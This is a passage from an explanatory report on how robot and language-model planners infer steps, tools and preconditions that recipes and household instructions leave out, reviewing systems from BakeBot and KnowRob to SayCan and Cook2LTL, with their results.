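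One such mistake spoils the whole recipe because none of the later actions requires the right ingredients. Mixing requires only that the bowl isn't empty, so the robot can mix a bowl of sugar, scrape it onto the sheet and bake it without violating any precondition. It can't add the flour later because it throws the mixing bowl away after scraping. An engineer could require every ingredient to be in the bowl before the robot scrapes it out, but that rule would be wrong for a recipe that keeps some sugar back to sprinkle on top.

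Errors matter less in following route directions than in following recipes. MacMahon and colleagues note that route directions often contain redundant information, so MARCO could ignore a phrase it did not understand and still find its way. It could also look for a chair mentioned in the directions, whereas BakeBot had no comparable way to detect that its dough contained no flour.

In physical tests, the robot attempted the biscuits 27 times and completed 16 runs, taking 142 minutes on average. Each of the two rounds of mixing took about 27 minutes, and each ingredient took about 8 minutes. Many of the failures came from the software that planned the robot's arm movements. People corrected minor problems during the runs, such as the robot's fingers slipping off the oven door. These runs provide little evidence about reading recipes or replanning because, according to Bollini's thesis, the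 robot followed prepared instructions with a fixed program that could do neither.

The version that read recipes and replanned made the biscuits three times and sugar cookies twice, and all five results were edible. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the older version, with its 59% success rate, would succeed five times in a row about 7% of the time.

### Someone has to write the precondition

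SHRDLU, STRIPS, MARCO and the lower level of BakeBot filled in a missing step only where an engineer had written down the precondition that revealed it. SHRDLU moved the green block because Winograd had made a clear top a condition of lifting, and MARCO turned towards the blue path because its builders had specified that a follower must face a path before walking along it. BakeBot's preheating is a partial exception. The program learned from recipes labelled by people that preheating tends to go with certain words, so it could not infer that the biscuits would fail without it.

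This works well when there are few actions to describe. STRIPS had seven for its test rooms, and MARCO had four. To add greasing a tray, an engineer would have to think of both a new skill and a new precondition. The robot would also need a way to tell whether the tray was greased. Bollini found that writing code to check BakeBot's conditions took "quite a bit of development time", even for one table and a toaster oven.

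## Can a robot look up what the instruction omits?

BakeBot's engineers wrote its preconditions themselves, although much of the information a kitchen robot needs is already recorded elsewhere. Dictionaries describe what a cup is, online shops show photographs of their products, and some recipes name the spatula that others omit. From about 2010, several groups built robots that consulted such sources when an instruction left something out. Many used an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and the relations between them. An ontology might list a refrigerator as a kind of container and as a place to store perishable food.

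### From a wikiHow page to a robot plan

*Understanding and Executing Instructions for Everyday Manipulation Tasks* (Tenorth, Nyga and Beetz, 2010) described a program that translated instructions from wikiHow and eHow into plans for a kitchen robot. Together, the two sites had almost 300,000 how-to articles. The program was supposed to produce a plan that nearly worked, and separate software would then find the bugs by running the plan in a simulated kitchen.

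Their main example is "Place the cup on the table". A parser first identifies the verb, its object and the phrase that gives the location. The program then has to decide what each word means, using WordNet, a database of word senses, and Cyc, a large ontology. "Cup" could be a drinking mug or a unit of volume. The program chooses the senses of the verb and the object together, by maximising

$$P(O, A \mid p) = P(O \mid A) \cdot P(A \mid p)$$

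where $A$ is the sense of the verb, $O$ is the sense of the object and $p$ is the preposition. The preposition helps to settle the verb, since "taking something from" usually means picking it up and "taking something to" means putting it somewhere. The verb then helps to settle the object, because people put mugs on tables more often than they put units of volume there. The probabilities came from a set of training instructions.

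At the next stage, the program can find gaps in an instruction because the ontology lists the information each action requires. For example, `PuttingSomethingSomewhere` requires an object and a destination, so the program can detect when an instruction gives no destination.

The system can fill in a missing detail using a model of the room, built from laser scans, that records the type, height and position of each piece of furniture. It can also use logs of where the robot or a person has put things before. Suppose the robot is told to put a cup "in front of the chair", with no mention of a table. The system learns a rule from the logs that tableware is on table 1 if its coordinates are between 0.6 and 1.8 in one direction and between 2.32 and 2.98 in the other. The rule gives the right answer for that room, but it would stop working if someone moved the table.

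Tenorth and colleagues tested the translation on 88 instructions from the training set and 64 new ones. Because the parser made many mistakes, they also ran the program with parses they corrected by hand.

| Instructions translated correctly | Program's own parses | Hand-made parses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training set | 65% | 80% |
| New instructions | 48% | 56% |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 80%", the highest of the four figures. The program achieved this on instructions it had trained on, using hand-made parses, after the researchers had added 72 missing links between WordNet and Cyc. Without that help, it translated just under half of the new instructions.

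These figures don't measure how well the system filled gaps. A translation counted as correct if it kept all the relevant information in the sentence, so an instruction that named no destination could be translated correctly and still lack one. Tenorth and colleagues acknowledged that the robot could not yet execute the plans, partly because the missing information still had to be inferred and partly because the robot could not handle objects well enough. They also mentioned gaps they did not know how to fill, such as the knowledge that a table needs one plate per person but only one soup tureen.

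### Two robots make a pancake

The following year the same group did get robots to cook from a wikiHow page. Beetz, Klank and colleagues, in *Robotic Roommates Making Pancakes*, describe a public experiment in which one robot fetched a bottle of pancake mix and another cooked and flipped the pancake. The instructions had seven steps: take the mix from the refrigerator, add milk and shake, pour the mix into a frying pan, wait 3 minutes, flip the pancake, wait 3 more minutes and put it on a plate. The generated plan consisted mostly of goals to achieve:

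```
mix in hand → mix in frying pan → wait 180 s → pancake flipped → wait 180 s → pancake on plate
```

The robots found the mix with the help of KnowRob, a knowledge system built around an ontology. KnowRob held the facts that pancake mix is perishable and that refrigerators are storage places for perishable goods. It also had a rule, written in the logic programming language Prolog, that an object may be in its storage place:

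```
possibleLocation(Obj, Loc) :- storagePlaceFor(Obj, Loc)
```

These imply that the mix may be in the refrigerator. To recognise the bottle, the robot compared its camera images with product photographs from GermanDeli.com, an online shop with about 3,500 items.

The refrigerator is a slightly odd example, because the first step of the instructions already says the mix is there. The rule would matter more for a recipe that starts with pouring. Beetz and colleagues found that web instructions are usually written as if everything were in the right place and hardly ever mention fetching it.

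The engineers supplied a good deal by hand. The robot had no routine for getting milk into a bottle, so they left that step out of the program and added the milk themselves. They gave the spatula a broader handle to suit the robot's oversized hand, taught the robot the flipping movement by demonstration, and wrote a formula that set the pouring time from the bottle's weight. Beetz and colleagues call the translation from web page to plan semi-automatic and say they hand-coded some of the actions.

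Neither the seven steps nor the generated plan mentions a spatula. The robot used one because its engineers had built the flipping routine around it, so it didn't have to infer which tool to use. Both also omit heating the pancake maker. The paper mentions in passing that the pancake maker was hot, so presumably a person had turned it on. If it had been cold, the robot could have poured the mix and waited three minutes as planned, and the problem would have become apparent only when the spatula slid into raw batter.

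### Inferring the tool

In *Everything Robots Always Wanted to Know about Housework* (2012), Nyga and Beetz set out to infer missing tools and locations from text. They first asked how many actions a household robot would need to know about. From 8,786 wikiHow articles on food and entertaining, they extracted about 53,000 instructions that contributed to a task, leaving out ones like "Be an artist". About 100 verbs covered almost all the articles, and the 15 most common accounted for more than half of the instructions. This is encouraging for anyone who has to describe actions by hand, although each verb applies to many different objects.

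For each verb, they proposed what they called a probabilistic robot action core. An action has several roles, such as the thing acted on (the "theme"), the instrument, the source and the goal. The action core is a joint probability distribution over everything that could fill those roles, so it records which fillers tend to go together. An instruction supplies some of the roles, and the program looks for the most probable way to fill the rest:

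$$\underset{\text{needed roles}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ P_{\text{action}}(\text{needed roles} \mid \text{given roles})$$

The instruction "Flip the pancake" includes the action and the object but not the tool. The program compares how probable each kind of tool is when someone is flipping a pancake and selects the most probable one, a spatula.

Nyga and Beetz implemented the distribution as a Markov logic network, which attaches a weight to each of a set of logical formulas. The probability of a complete description $x$ of the action is

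$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of formula $i$, $n_i(x)$ is the number of times the formula holds in $x$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A description becomes more probable when it satisfies formulas with high weights.

In their example, "Fill the sink with water", the parser marks "sink" as the direct object and "water" as following "with". Using the learned weights, the program makes water the theme and the sink the goal, and leaves the source empty. It then adds an unnamed object as the source and compares the kinds of object it could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formula pairing water with a tap has a weight of 2, the one for a bottle has a weight of 0, and everything else is equal. A tap is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as a bottle, so the program fills in the tap.

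The model was trained on only three sentences: one about filling a cup with tap water, one about putting milk in a bowl, and one about filling both a cup and a pot with water. It then assigned the right senses and roles to the words in all ten test instructions, even though none of the objects in them had appeared in training. WordNet groups concepts into broader classes, so the model could apply what it had learned about cups and bowls to other containers.

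The inference about the tap is weaker evidence. Only one training sentence named a source, a tap, so the model had no example of anything coming from elsewhere. For the test instruction "Fill a glass with juice", the model labelled the glass and the juice correctly, but the paper doesn't report where it would have sent a robot to get the juice. Nyga and Beetz kept the experiment small because learning and inference in these networks take so much computation, although they had already paid crowd workers to label more than 1,400 instructions covering eight common verbs.

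A larger training set would help only with knowledge that some writers state. The program can infer a spatula that an instruction doesn't mention because other people have written "with a spatula". Nyga and Beetz also list what a robot must know to push a spatula under a pancake. It must hold the spatula by the handle, put only the blade under the pancake, and keep the blade between the pancake and the pan. Few recipe writers state any of this, for the reason Grice's maxims suggest.

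### Demonstrations and recipes as sources

One way to find the steps that recipe writers leave out is to record what people do. For *Tell Me Dave*, Misra, Sung, Lee and Saxena (2016) collected written descriptions of household tasks and logs of people doing those tasks in an online robot simulator. A person who forgets to mention picking up the cup still has to pick it up in the simulator, so the logs contain actions that the descriptions omit.

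Misra and colleagues used the logs to build a library that links verbs and surroundings to sequences of actions. A sequence that worked in one kitchen may not work in another. Boiling water, for example, takes different actions depending on which objects are there and what state they are in. The program therefore scores each candidate sequence with an energy function and looks for the one with the lowest score. The score is lower when the actions fit the words of the instruction, the objects in the room and the constraints of the task. The program did better than earlier methods in simulation, and the researchers also ran some of its sequences on a real robot.

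Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning*, went back to text but needed no one to label it. Their example is a person who says "pour me some water" to a robot holding a bottle. On the table are scissors, a plate, some bell peppers and a cup. The system turns the request into a verb with two roles and finds one of them empty:

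```
(pour, Theme: water, Destination: ?)
```

It then tries each object it can see as the destination, writes the result as a phrase such as "pour water to the cup", and scores the phrase with a language model. This was a small neural network trained on about 14,000 descriptions of cooking videos and more than 150,000 recipes. It estimates the probability of a phrase one word at a time:

$$p(u_1, \ldots, u_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(u_t \mid u_1, \ldots, u_{t-1})$$

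The robot chooses the object that gives the most probable phrase. Chen and colleagues reason that people tend to leave out what is obvious to the listener, so the most ordinary completion is probably the one the speaker meant. Their scoring rule applies an argument close to Grice's about quantity.

For the test, crowd workers rated the plausibility of complete phrases from 1 to 5. Each test question had six candidates, one with an average rating above 4 and five with ratings below 2. The language model chose the plausible one 70% of the time, compared with 62% for counting how often the words appeared in the same sentence, 52% for a knowledge graph called ConceptNet, and 15% for random guessing.

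Results varied a lot between verbs. The language model scored 94% on "fill" and 88% on "blend", but on "pour", the verb in the paper's own example, it scored 60%, compared with 74% for simple counting. With only about 50 questions per verb, some of these differences may be due to chance. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because people had judged every wrong answer clearly implausible. A real kitchen often has two reasonable destinations, such as a cup and a glass.

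The system always picks the object with the highest score, even if the runner-up scores almost as high. Chen and colleagues suggested that a later version should talk to the person when it wasn't confident.

### Asking for the missing fact

The year before, in *Grounding Robot Plans from Natural Language Instructions with Incomplete World Knowledge*, Nyga, Roy and colleagues had built a robot that asks for information and then does the work itself, unlike BakeBot, which asked its human partner to carry out a step it had no skill for.

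When a person says "Prepare breakfast", the program finds no description of that task in its knowledge and asks what breakfast the person wants. The person answers, "I want cereal and a fruit". The robot can see an apple, and its taxonomy lists apples as fruit. Its model also associates cereal with milk, so it adds milk to the plan, although the person didn't mention it.

There is no milk in sight, so the program estimates where it might be. In the paper's example, it first gives a 58% probability that the milk is in the refrigerator. If the robot finds none there, the program recalculates, and a cabinet becomes the most likely place at 61%. A program with a fixed rule that milk is in the refrigerator could not direct the robot anywhere else.

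Nyga and colleagues tested the system on 19 wikiHow tasks, such as making a milkshake, with 50 trials in each of three conditions.

| What the robot lacked | Correct plans | Comparison method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact object named, though a more specific kind was there | 96% | 62% |
| Sight of an object that was stored away | 70% | 42% |
| A description of how to do the task, which a person then supplied | 48% | none |

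The comparison method chose objects and locations by how similar their names were in meaning. The 48% is the most informative figure for a robot that relies on asking. The researchers removed a task's description from the system's knowledge and gave it back when the robot asked, so the person answering always knew the answer and gave it in full. The robot still produced the wrong plan about half the time, either because it did not notice that it lacked the knowledge or because it misunderstood the reply.

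In *AdaptBot* (Singh, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), the program asks people for smaller pieces of information. It gets a draft plan from a language model and checks each object and action against a knowledge graph, a network of facts about the particular kitchen. If the draft includes an onion and the graph doesn't, the program first tries a related word and then asks the language model again. If that fails, it asks a person whether there is an onion and, if so, where it is and whether the robot can boil or fry it.

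The program stores the answers, so it shouldn't have to ask about onions again. The paper's sample entry for an onion includes the fact that it needs cleaning, a commonsense precondition of slicing it. In simulated tests on 30 cooking tasks and 12 cleaning tasks, the combination did considerably better than a language model alone. In the experiments, people's answers were always assumed to be right.

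### Hand-built knowledge in the age of language models

Some researchers still write the knowledge by hand. In *The Proof is in the Almond Cookies*, Van Trijp, Beuls and Van Eecke (2024) study how a program could understand one recipe for almond crescent cookies in enough detail for a robot to make them. The program keeps a list of the things currently in use in the kitchen and consults it while parsing the recipe. When it reaches "mix thoroughly", it gets the missing object from the list. When "the dough" first appears, in the fifth instruction, it can match the phrase to a mixture on the list.

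The program turns even an ingredient line into an action with blanks to fill. "116 grams sugar" becomes an operation called `fetch-and-proportion`. The recipe gives the ingredient and the amount but omits other details, such as the object that results. The program looks for these in its ontology, its memory of earlier steps and a simulation of the kitchen. The researchers count each blank as an open question, so they can plot how many questions have come up so far and where the program found each answer.

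All this took 56 hand-written grammar rules and 40 predefined cooking operations. The study includes no success rate for other recipes, although the researchers and their colleagues have released a benchmark of 30 recipes with a simulator for running them. They hope to have programs learn the grammar.

RoboEarth, a European project of the early 2010s, aimed to be a World Wide Web for robots. Robots could download "action recipes", structured descriptions of tasks, and adapt them to their own surroundings. Experts had to write these recipes by hand, which was impractical given the number of tasks in a home. In *RecipeMasterLLM*, Bozcuoğlu and Liu (2025) use a fairly small language model to reduce this work. They trained it on 350 action recipes, some of them written by GPT-4, and gave it access to a map of the room.

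The system then checks the model's plan against the knowledge graph. If the plan refers to an object that isn't in the room or a concept that isn't in the graph, a query fails, and the system discards the plan and tries again. Out of 100 attempts at each request, the number of usable plans ranged from 73 for "Clean the Dining Table" to 97 for "Perceive Objects on the Dining Table".

A plan can be usable in this sense and still be bad. For "Serve me a drink", the model chose a mug from a scene that also contained a vase, a strawberry, an apple and some headphones. The published plan has the robot pick up the mug and hand it over, with no step that puts a drink in it. For "Clean the Dining Table", the plan sends every object on the table to the trash, and the paper gives the same mug as an example of an object the robot has perceived there. Both plans pass because every name in them exists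 in the graph, and nothing in the graph rules out throwing away crockery.

### An answer for every blank

The main attraction of these systems is that an engineer can trace an inference to its source. After the pancake experiment, someone could ask the robot why it had opened the refrigerator door, and its software would use a log of goals and actions to produce the answer, "Because I wanted to grasp the pancake mix." If the robot looks in the wrong place for the mix, an engineer can find and correct the fact responsible without retraining anything. *Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases by Combining 3D Scene Graphs* (2025) makes this case for a system that answers queries such as which objects breakfast requires. It describes planning from a knowledge graph as more structured and interpretable than using a language model, but limited to the concepts someone has defined in advance.

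That limit is severe in practice. When Tenorth and colleagues gave their program hand-made parses of new instructions, it failed on 28 of them, 20 because a word had no link to a concept in Cyc. About 11,000 Cyc concepts already had links, but "saucepan" did not. Adding eight links, including that one, raised the share of correctly translated instructions for boiling an egg from 33% to 57%. Each repair took little work and would help with many other recipes, but someone had to notice the failure first. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of things that must be described. *Everything robots need to know about cooking actions* (Kümpel, Scheibl and colleagues, 2025) groups recipe instructions into six core categories of manipulation task.

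Coverage also depends on which roles the designers gave each action. Most of these methods find an empty role and choose something to fill it, which works for unnamed tools, omitted objects and unstated locations, but much less well for unstated conditions. With the biscuit recipe from the start of this report, a system like Nyga and Beetz's could plausibly infer a mixing bowl for the beating and a spoon for the dough. Nothing would prompt it to check the oven for a frying pan, because "bake" has no role for things that should not be there.

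## Can a language model write the missing steps?

The systems that looked up missing knowledge could fill only the blanks their designers had given each action. A large language model is not limited to these blanks and can write any step that people have put into words. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested this ability in models with no training on robots by having them plan chores in VirtualHome, the simulated home for which Puig and colleagues had collected their programs.

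### Breakfast in a simulated home

Huang and colleagues gave the model one finished example followed by the name of a new task. With one of their examples, the prompt for breakfast looks like this, with the middle steps condensed:

```
Task: Read book
Step 1: Walk to home office
(Steps 2 to 6: fetch a novel, then find a chair and sit on it)
Step 7: Read novel

Task: Breakfast
```

The model then continues the text. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, produced this plan:

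```
walk to kitchen → find cereal → pour cereal into bowl → pour milk into bowl
→ walk to living room → sit on couch → eat cereal
```

A person would understand the plan well, but the character never fetches the bowl or the milk, and walks to the living room without picking up the cereal. The example in the prompt also affected the results. In GPT-3's plan for vacuuming, the character picks up the vacuum cleaner, finds a chair and sits on it before starting to vacuum, almost certainly because of the book in the example.

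The simulator accepts only 47,522 exact instructions, each combining one of 42 actions with particular objects. "Microwave the chocolate milk" is not among them. Huang and colleagues therefore used a second, smaller language model to turn every phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. For each phrase $\hat{a}$ that GPT-3 proposes and each allowed instruction $a$, the program computes

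$$\cos\big(f(\hat{a}), f(a)\big) + \beta\, P(\hat{a})$$

where $f$ gives the vector, the cosine measures how closely two vectors align, $P$ is the average log-probability that GPT-3 gave the words of its phrase, and $\beta$ is a weight of 0.3. The highest-scoring instruction becomes the next step.

The program does this one step at a time. It adds the chosen instruction to the prompt before GPT-3 writes the next step, so GPT-3 continues from what the character can actually do. It also picks the example to suit the task, such as shaving for a task about applying lotion. With all three changes, the breakfast plan became:

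```
walk to dining room → walk to freezer → find freezer → open freezer → find bread
→ grab bread → close freezer → find toaster → plug in toaster
→ put bread on plate → switch on toaster
```

This plan includes two steps that people often leave out, closing the freezer and plugging in the toaster, but it puts the bread on a plate and switches on an empty toaster.

Huang and colleagues tested whether plans for 88 chores were executable and correct. A plan counted as executable if the simulator recognised every instruction and every action's preconditions held. Ten people judged correctness, meaning whether the steps would complete the task.

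| Planner | Executable | Judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), free text | 39% | 29% |
| Codex (12 billion), free text | 18% | 65% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), free text | 8% | 78% |
| Codex with all three changes | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-3 with all three changes | 73% | 66% |
| Smaller GPT-3 trained on VirtualHome programs | 66% | 65% |
| People using VirtualHome's blocks | 100% | 70% |

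GPT-2 beat the larger models on executability in free text mostly by ignoring the task and repeating the example.

The changes made plans far more executable but somewhat less correct, mainly because of two problems. The matching handled compound phrases badly, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which had no good equivalent among the allowed instructions. The program also stopped when no allowed instruction was close enough, which cut some plans short. GPT-3's plan for putting on shoes became "find shoes, turn to shoes, point at shoes, wash shoes", which can run to the end without any shoes being put on. The drop in correctness is uncertain, since the standard errors are 5 to 8 points, but it appeared for both models.

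Neither executability nor the human ratings show clearly how many missing steps the models supplied. A plan can be non-executable because of unrecognised wording or unmet preconditions, and the published figures don't separate the two. Huang and colleagues also noticed that raters could accept plans that left out commonsense actions because the raters overlooked the same actions. For example, GPT-2 sometimes planned "Go to sleep" as the single step "Go to bed".

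When the prompt also included people's written descriptions of the chores, GPT-3's plans shared more of their steps with human-written programs (31% instead of 24%, measured by the longest sequence in common), but executability only rose from 73% to 74%. This is what one would expect if written instructions mostly convey the method and leave out the preconditions.

### Recipes as formulas

Cook2LTL, which Mavrogiannis and colleagues built the following year, starts from recipes instead of task names. The program first fills in objects that the recipe leaves out and labels each step's verb, what the verb applies to, and where, how, for how long and at what temperature to do it. "Refrigerate the apple" becomes `Refrigerate(Apple)`. The researchers trained the labelling model on 1,000 recipe steps they had labelled by hand.

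If the robot has no skill for the verb, GPT-3.5 rewrites the action as a short Python function. The prompt lists the robot's skills on its first line and then gives two example functions, which encourages the model to use only the listed skills. An engineer can adapt the prompt to a different robot by changing the first line.

The program stores each function so that it doesn't have to prompt the model for it again. In the paper's egg example, the model breaks the task of boiling eggs into the robot's basic actions. Later prompts list `boil` as an available action, so the model can use it in other plans.

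Finally, Cook2LTL records the order of the actions in linear temporal logic, a notation that engineers originally developed for checking computer programs. Refrigerating the apple takes four basic actions, $\psi_1$ to $\psi_4$:

$$\mathcal{F}(\psi_1 \wedge \mathcal{F}(\psi_2 \wedge \mathcal{F}(\psi_3 \wedge \mathcal{F}\,\psi_4)))$$

$\mathcal{F}$ means "at some point from now on" and $\wedge$ means "and". The robot must do $\psi_1$ at some point, then $\psi_2$ at some point after that, and so on. Another operator, $\mathcal{U}$, means "until" and is useful for recipe lines such as "stir until smooth". The formula fixes the order of the steps but doesn't include their preconditions. If the language model left out the step of opening the fridge, the formula would only put the remaining steps in order.

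On 50 recipes, storing the functions cut calls to the language model by 51%, running time by 59% and cost by 42%. "Executability", the share of planned actions that the system can carry out, rose from 91% to 94%. A plan that left out cracking the eggs before whisking them could still score 100%, provided the robot had a skill for whisking.

A separate test in a simulated kitchen checked whether the robot reached its goal. It ran four simple tasks in five sets of ten attempts each.

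| Task | Successes per ten, new plan each time | Successes per ten, stored plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microwave the potato | 5.4 | 8 |
| Chop the tomato | 2.4 | 4 |
| Cut the bread | 9 | 8 |
| Refrigerate the apple | 7.6 | 8 |

The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they must be counts out of ten, because sets of ten attempts could not average 5.4%. For the stored plans, the average of 8 and the reported spread are exactly what four perfect sets and one set of ten failures would give. If the first plan omitted something essential, the robot repeated the mistake nine more times, because the system did not use the failure to correct the stored plan.

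### What writers never write down

GPT-3's cereal plan leaves out roughly what a person would leave out, plausibly because language models learn from text and people seldom write down what everybody knows. Grice's maxims would predict this tendency, which researchers call reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the example that "people murder" is a more likely phrase in text than "people breathe". If hardly anyone writes about checking an oven for frying pans, a model that has learned to predict text may hardly ever suggest it. A model used to complete a recipe would then tend to leave out the same steps as the recipe's writer.

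Researchers have tested parts of this argument using colours. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people about the colours of 521 common objects. Language models' answers matched the skewed pattern in text more closely than they matched what people see. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger models, including GPT-3, and concluded that these could overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Colour may be a fairly easy case, though, because some people do write that bananas are yellow.

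Kamath and colleagues found less benefit from scale when they studied image captions, which rarely mention what is absent from a picture or what happened before it. In one family of image models, larger models and more data barely improved performance on questions about absence. The best commercial model in their test, OpenAI's o1, answered 65% of those questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing and an estimated 100% for people. That model is now old, but questions about absence matter in a kitchen, where a robot may need to know that there is no frying pan in the oven.

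When the researchers specifically asked people to mention something absent, 52% of captions did, compared with 2% under ordinary instructions. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests doing something similar for text, by collecting ordinary facts from people and adding them to the training data. This would be harder for preconditions, because someone would have to know which ones to ask about. Having a language model write the extra data doesn't avoid the problem either, because Kamath and colleagues found the same bias in captions written by GPT-4.

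None of these experiments tested household preconditions, and the more direct evidence is mixed. Six of the seven models in the car wash test usually failed to account for the car having to be there, but the language model that Bachner and Gamliel tested included closing the fridge, and GPT-3 included plugging in the toaster. Training data also includes appliance manuals and beginners' questions, which spell out many things that recipe writers skip, so models are probably most likely to miss conditions that nobody mentions anywhere.

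Newer models write good procedures by human standards. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 6,885 wikiHow procedures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote complete plans from the task name alone, and an automated judge found no critical failure in 92% of them. When choosing a missing step from four options, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 74% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 78%.

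The 92% doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol can supply what people leave out, because the judge compared each plan with the steps in the wikiHow article and could easily miss an omission that the article shared. The multiple-choice test has a similar limit, since people had written down every missing step. *SIMMER* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which recent models write complete sequences of actions for a simulated kitchen.

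### Learning from instructional videos

Instructional videos, like the simulator logs that Misra and colleagues used, record steps that writers skip. In *RECIPE*, Seminara, Furnari and Torresani (2026) trained models to write the remaining steps of a task from a video of its first part. In the main version, one model summarised the video in words and another planned from the summary.

The narration in instructional videos is too messy to use as an answer key. When Seminara and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to imitate steps extracted from narrations, its score fell from 31% to 12%. They got better results by using the narrations to mark the model's own attempts. For each attempt, the program searches captions from 1.2 million videos for the 25 that best match the steps in order. It then calculates an alignment score $A$ between 0 and 1, with deductions for skipped or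 extra steps. The attempt gets credit only for what it adds to the steps already done:

$$\rho = \frac{A(\text{done} + \text{new}) - A(\text{done})}{1 - A(\text{done})}$$

If $\rho$ is below 0.1, the attempt gets no positive reward. Without this rule, a model could score well by repeating the steps it had been given. Training then makes the better attempts more likely.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 39% to 47% on the datasets used in training and from 33% to 46% on new ones. Another language model assigned the scores by comparing each plan with a reference. GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model without this training, scored 56% and 70%, so the method improved small models but did not bring them up to the level of a stronger one.

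The trained model's plans sometimes didn't fit what had already happened. In one video, a person was tightening a bolt to install a bicycle wheel, and the only step left was to secure the wheel. The model's plan was to remove the wheel and grease the bearings, and it scored 2 out of 30. In another, sliced tomatoes were already on a plate, but the model's plan was to mix the cheese in a bowl and then arrange the tomatoes on a dish again.

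The planner learns about each task from video, but its training reward uses only the captions. If a cook closes the fridge without mentioning it, a plan that includes that step earns no reward for it and may even score slightly lower, because the alignment counts it as extra. The method therefore loses much of the advantage that video should have over text.

### Acting before looking

Some of the missing details are specific to one kitchen, such as which cupboard holds the mugs, and a model has to look to find them. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined how often language-model agents act without the facts they need. They sorted 30 of GPT-5 mini's failed runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, according to whether the necessary information had appeared before the mistake.

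In 20 of the 30 failed runs, the information had already appeared and the agent didn't use it, so another look around the room would have added nothing new. In 8, the agent had never found the information. The other 2 fitted neither description.

A simple script assigned these labels based on how far each run got. If the agent never saw the object it needed, or saw only one of two, the script labelled the run "incomplete". It labelled the run "overlooked" if the agent saw the object but never picked it up, picked it up but didn't heat, clean or cool it as required, or never got it to the right place. The labels don't show why the agent stopped. An agent that found a potato and then got stuck in a loop would count as having overlooked it, so the figure of 20 may be too high.

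Jiang and colleagues then added a second agent that runs before each action. It reads the history, looks again if necessary, and reports where the main agent is, what it is holding, what it has seen and which places it hasn't visited. The main agent then chooses its action again. On 109 chores, GPT-5 mini's success rate rose from 71% to 78%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B improved from 81% to 88%. When GPT-5 mini instead criticised its own proposed actions without new observations, its success rate fell to 62%.

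## How does SayCan pick a step that the robot can carry out?

A language model that plans from text alone has no information about the room or what the robot's arm can do. When Google researchers typed "I spilled my drink, can you help?", GPT-3 suggested trying a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help a robot that can't operate one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called SayCan that avoids such suggestions. It chooses each step by combining an estimate of how well a skill suits the instruction with an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed at it from where it is now.

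### Two scores for every skill

SayCan starts with a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". The robot had wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper. The researchers proposed 551 skills, but the main tests relied on a few kinds: finding an object, picking it up, going somewhere and putting the object down. The tests used 15 objects and five places, including two counters and a trash can.

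The "say" half of SayCan is a language model that scores the skills on the list instead of writing a plan. The program presents the instruction as the start of a dialogue with a robot, then calculates the probability the model assigns to each skill's description as the robot's next words. Chen and colleagues had scored possible destinations for a cup of water similarly. The system can't choose to use a vacuum cleaner because that skill isn't on the list.

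The "can" half is a value function, which comes from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards. It predicts how much reward the robot will collect from its current state. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 if the skill succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward is $1 \times p + 0 \times (1 - p) = p$. The predicted reward is therefore a numerical measure of affordance, an estimate of the chance that the skill will succeed.

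*Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) explains that the value functions were trained in a simulator, on images altered to look more realistic. The robot learned the movements separately, by imitating 68,000 demonstrations that people gave by remote control over 11 months, plus 12,000 of its own successful attempts.

SayCan multiplies the two scores and picks the skill with the highest product:

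$$\pi_n = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \; p(\ell_\pi \mid i, \ell_{\pi_0}, \ldots, \ell_{\pi_{n-1}}) \cdot p(c_\pi \mid s_n, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the list of skills, $\pi$ is one of them and $\ell_\pi$ is its description. The first factor is the language model's score for that description, given the instruction $i$ and the descriptions of the steps already taken, $\ell_{\pi_0}$ to $\ell_{\pi_{n-1}}$. In the second factor, $s_n$ is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds. The result, $\pi_n$, is the next step.

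The robot carries out that step, and the program adds the step's description to the dialogue. The program then scores the whole list again from the new state. The list also includes "done", and the loop ends when "done" gets the highest score.

Multiplying the scores makes sense if a failed skill does nothing for the task and the language model's score is the probability that a successful one helps. The first assumption ignores the harm a failure can do, since knocking a glass off the counter and closing the gripper on empty air both count as zero.

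### Why the robot looks for the sponge first

Suppose someone asks for a sponge and there is none in view. These scores are invented:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model gives picking up the sponge a higher score than finding one. But when each score is multiplied by the robot's chance of success, finding a sponge scores 0.27 and picking it up scores 0.03, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Once the robot has reached the sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.9. If the language model now scores that skill at 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the robot picks up the sponge.

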